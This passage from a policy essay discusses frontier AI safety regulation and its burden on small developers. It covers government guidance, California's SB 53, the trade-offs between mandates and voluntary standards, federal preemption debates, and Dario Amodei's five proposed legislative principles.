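A government can also write the guidance. Before the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which covered practices in nine areas, including testing, security, misuse and reporting. The document drew on ideas from companies, researchers and others, and the government asked leading developers to publish their own policies in the same areas. The government intended the document for the few organisations at the frontier and warned that some of the practices did not suit less capable systems. A small firm could use it for little more than learning what careful developers were thinking about.

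Later British publications are more practical. The AI Security Institute's Inspect is a program that small developers can use, rather than a list of principles. In January 2025, the government published a voluntary code on the cybersecurity of AI, with a guide that works through examples such as a company building a chatbot on another developer's model. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a guide to the risks of generative AI that lists about 200 possible actions. The list is thorough but far too long for a team of five unless someone tells them where to start.

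Public agencies have an advantage in publishing safety guidelines because they have no product to protect, but they depend on companies for much of what they know. Incident reports under SB 53 could solve part of this problem if officials turned them into advice. For instance, California could publish a page on a common fault in test environments without naming any developer. It would have to do this within weeks, because an annual summary would come too late to serve as a warning.

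Simplified compliance mostly helps a company like Mistral, which trains large models and already has legal duties. It could use a standard form, submit fewer reports or rely on an assessment of a similar model. The firm with the chat service gains little, since most of these duties never applied to it. Regulators can save companies time by shortening forms without making anyone less safe, but shortening tests as well may leave a danger undetected.

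Publicly funded testing could help small firms that build on open-weight models. As an invented example, suppose a public laboratory spent $500,000 testing each of the 20 most widely used models. If 10,000 small firms built on them, the total of $10 million would come to $1,000 per firm. The laboratory could publish its results, along with tests that firms could use to check whether further training had weakened a safeguard. The main saving would come from firms not having to test the same original model separately to find out whether it can help make a pathogen.

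SB 53 takes a small step in this direction by providing for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes as infrastructure for start-ups and researchers. The California Legislature's own analysis more cautiously describes the law as setting up a consortium to design a framework for the cluster. The machines still have to be paid for, and even then a small firm would need people who know which tests to run.

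Europe offers supervised "sandboxes", in which companies can try out AI systems with a regulator's guidance, generally free for small firms. They could be very helpful to a firm with a particular product and a list of questions. But a regulator can guide only a limited number of companies at once, so published advice will reach more of them.

### Mandates and voluntary standards compared

A mandate covers companies that would never volunteer. Meta could refuse to sign the European code, but it must comply with the Act. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's view that the public is in danger if even one company abandons its voluntary commitments, including those in the White House accord. The weakness of a mandate is that a law covering every firm would impose costs on thousands of smaller companies that pose little danger, whereas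 a voluntary guide can be free to every firm.

Voluntary standards can change faster than laws. Anthropic published five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, while the audit requirement Illinois passed that year will not apply before 2028. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei argued in September that companies should set standards together alongside lawmaking, because laws take time. But companies can weaken their promises just as quickly, and customers may not notice.

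Expertise is harder to compare because lawmakers borrow so much of it from developers. SB 53 took the idea of a framework with capability thresholds from companies that already had one. Governments can hire evaluators, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that much of what they would need is missing. It finds that OpenAI's proposal for a federal law describes the override of state laws in far more detail than how to measure capabilities, how to define thresholds or which organisations would do the assessing. Policymakers would have to do most of the work of building these, and a mandate to pass a test has little value until a good test exists.

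Mandates have a clear advantage in enforcement, at least on paper. In the earlier example of a test that would delay a leading developer's model by three weeks, skipping the test would be profitable unless it led to a loss of more than $2 billion. No trade association could collect that much, and California's penalty is also far smaller. A European fine of 3 per cent could just exceed $2 billion if OpenAI's revenue for a full year reached the rate of nearly $70 billion that Axios reported in September.

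Legislators also have a better claim to set rules for an industry than its largest companies do, because voters can remove legislators and small companies can object in public before a vote, if they have the time. A leading developer can send lawyers to comment on a bill, but the founder of a five-person firm will probably never hear of it. Governments that want to know what rules such firms can use will have to ask them.

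Companies can work out methods that change often, while the law sets a minimum for every company above a certain size. The minimum could consist of duties that don't depend on a perfect test, such as reporting serious incidents, telling customers about known weaknesses and keeping public promises.

### The case for waiting

Ball also makes the most careful case for delay. He argues that existing common law already lets people sue when AI harms them, so Congress should require transparency and otherwise hold back. His proposal would bar states from passing several kinds of AI law for three years, to give everyone time to decide what they want from the technology. Frazier likewise worries that legal definitions may not fit the next generation of models, since many bills are written as if AI will stay the same.

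A law passed too early can do lasting damage if it names a particular method of monitoring, because companies may keep using that method after a better one appears. Smaller developers would have to pay for the old method and would find it harder to sell the new one.

Waiting has its own risks, however. The Institute for Law & AI describes how the US Commerce Department put export controls on Fable, an Anthropic model, because of a security vulnerability. Whether or not this was justified, the government seems to have been surprised and used powers that were never designed for frontier AI, with no due process for the company. A government without a law for such cases may do nothing, or may act drastically in a way no company could have planned for. Drastic action should worry smaller developers in particular, because they have fewer lawyers to fight an improvised order.

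Lawsuits are also better at compensating people than at warning other companies, because a case can take years and end in a confidential settlement. Ball wrote before the test incidents of 2026, which make it harder to argue that nobody yet knows what to regulate. His argument is still persuasive for rules that depend on unfinished measurements, but it gives little reason to delay incident reporting.

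### Washington and the states

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law on frontier safety, and much of the argument has been about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025, Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei opposed the ban because it would have left the country with neither state action nor a national policy. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

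Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a more modest plan from June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The plan would block conflicting state laws for three years in exchange for federal rules. The draft, called the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large frontier developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

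Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposal, and only for the safety functions that law covers. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says states should stay free to regulate matters such as child safety. This exception affects small firms more than the rest of the debate does. The 20-person company is exempt from every frontier safety law in the country, but it could face different rules on teenagers in each state where it has users. A single federal rule on chatbots for children might save it more trouble than any decision about frontier models.

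Democrats won both houses of Congress and full control of six more states in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which expects that states may move faster than Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for requiring frontier developers to have frameworks, but calls the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain because Trump can still veto a bill.

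### Amodei's five principles for legislation

On 30 November, the same day OpenAI called for shared thresholds, Amodei (2026) published "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois, but by June Amodei had decided that transparency was no longer enough. The new outline has five principles.

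1. *Risk assessments.* Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a model or use it internally, and not only before they release it.
2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models. They would also stage cyberattacks on companies to see how well they protect model weights, according to Deutscher's *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (2026).
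3. *Embedded evaluators.* Independent experts would have access to a company much like that of its employees, and could check whether it does what it claims.
4. *A limit on self-improvement.* A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build later ones. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) explains that researchers would use this time for safety tests and better security.
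5. *Pacing.* The government could block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching progress on safety.

Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He has begun to apply parts of the outline at Anthropic, which postponed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks. InfoCom reports that Anthropic also plans to try a 14-day waiting period. This is less than a quarter of the shortest period he wants the law to require, presumably because Anthropic would be waiting alone.

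Critics disagree about whether the outline is too strict or too weak. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, points out that nobody can enforce the thresholds until someone develops the measurements, which Amodei concedes are unfinished. Desai also suspects leading developers of designing barriers against cheaper Chinese rivals. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. thezvi supports most of the outline but doubts the assessments and audits would have any real force. He adds that companies with embedded evaluators have so far not given them the full access an employee would have, partly to protect intellectual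 property.

The effect of a mandate on smaller developers depends on whom it covers. Anthropic's June framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also exceed a threshold for AI revenue or research spending. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants to review these criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on capability, since dangerous models will probably take less computing power in future. A capability threshold would track danger more closely, but a small company would have to test its model to find out whether the law applied, and would need a cheap public test to do so.

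Embedded evaluators could help other developers the most. They would see which safeguards fail in practice, which published frameworks usually don't cover. A law could require them to publish general lessons after a company has fixed the fault. Amodei writes that Anthropic's founders hoped other companies would adopt its "technical safety innovations, once published", but none of his five principles would require anyone to publish such innovations.
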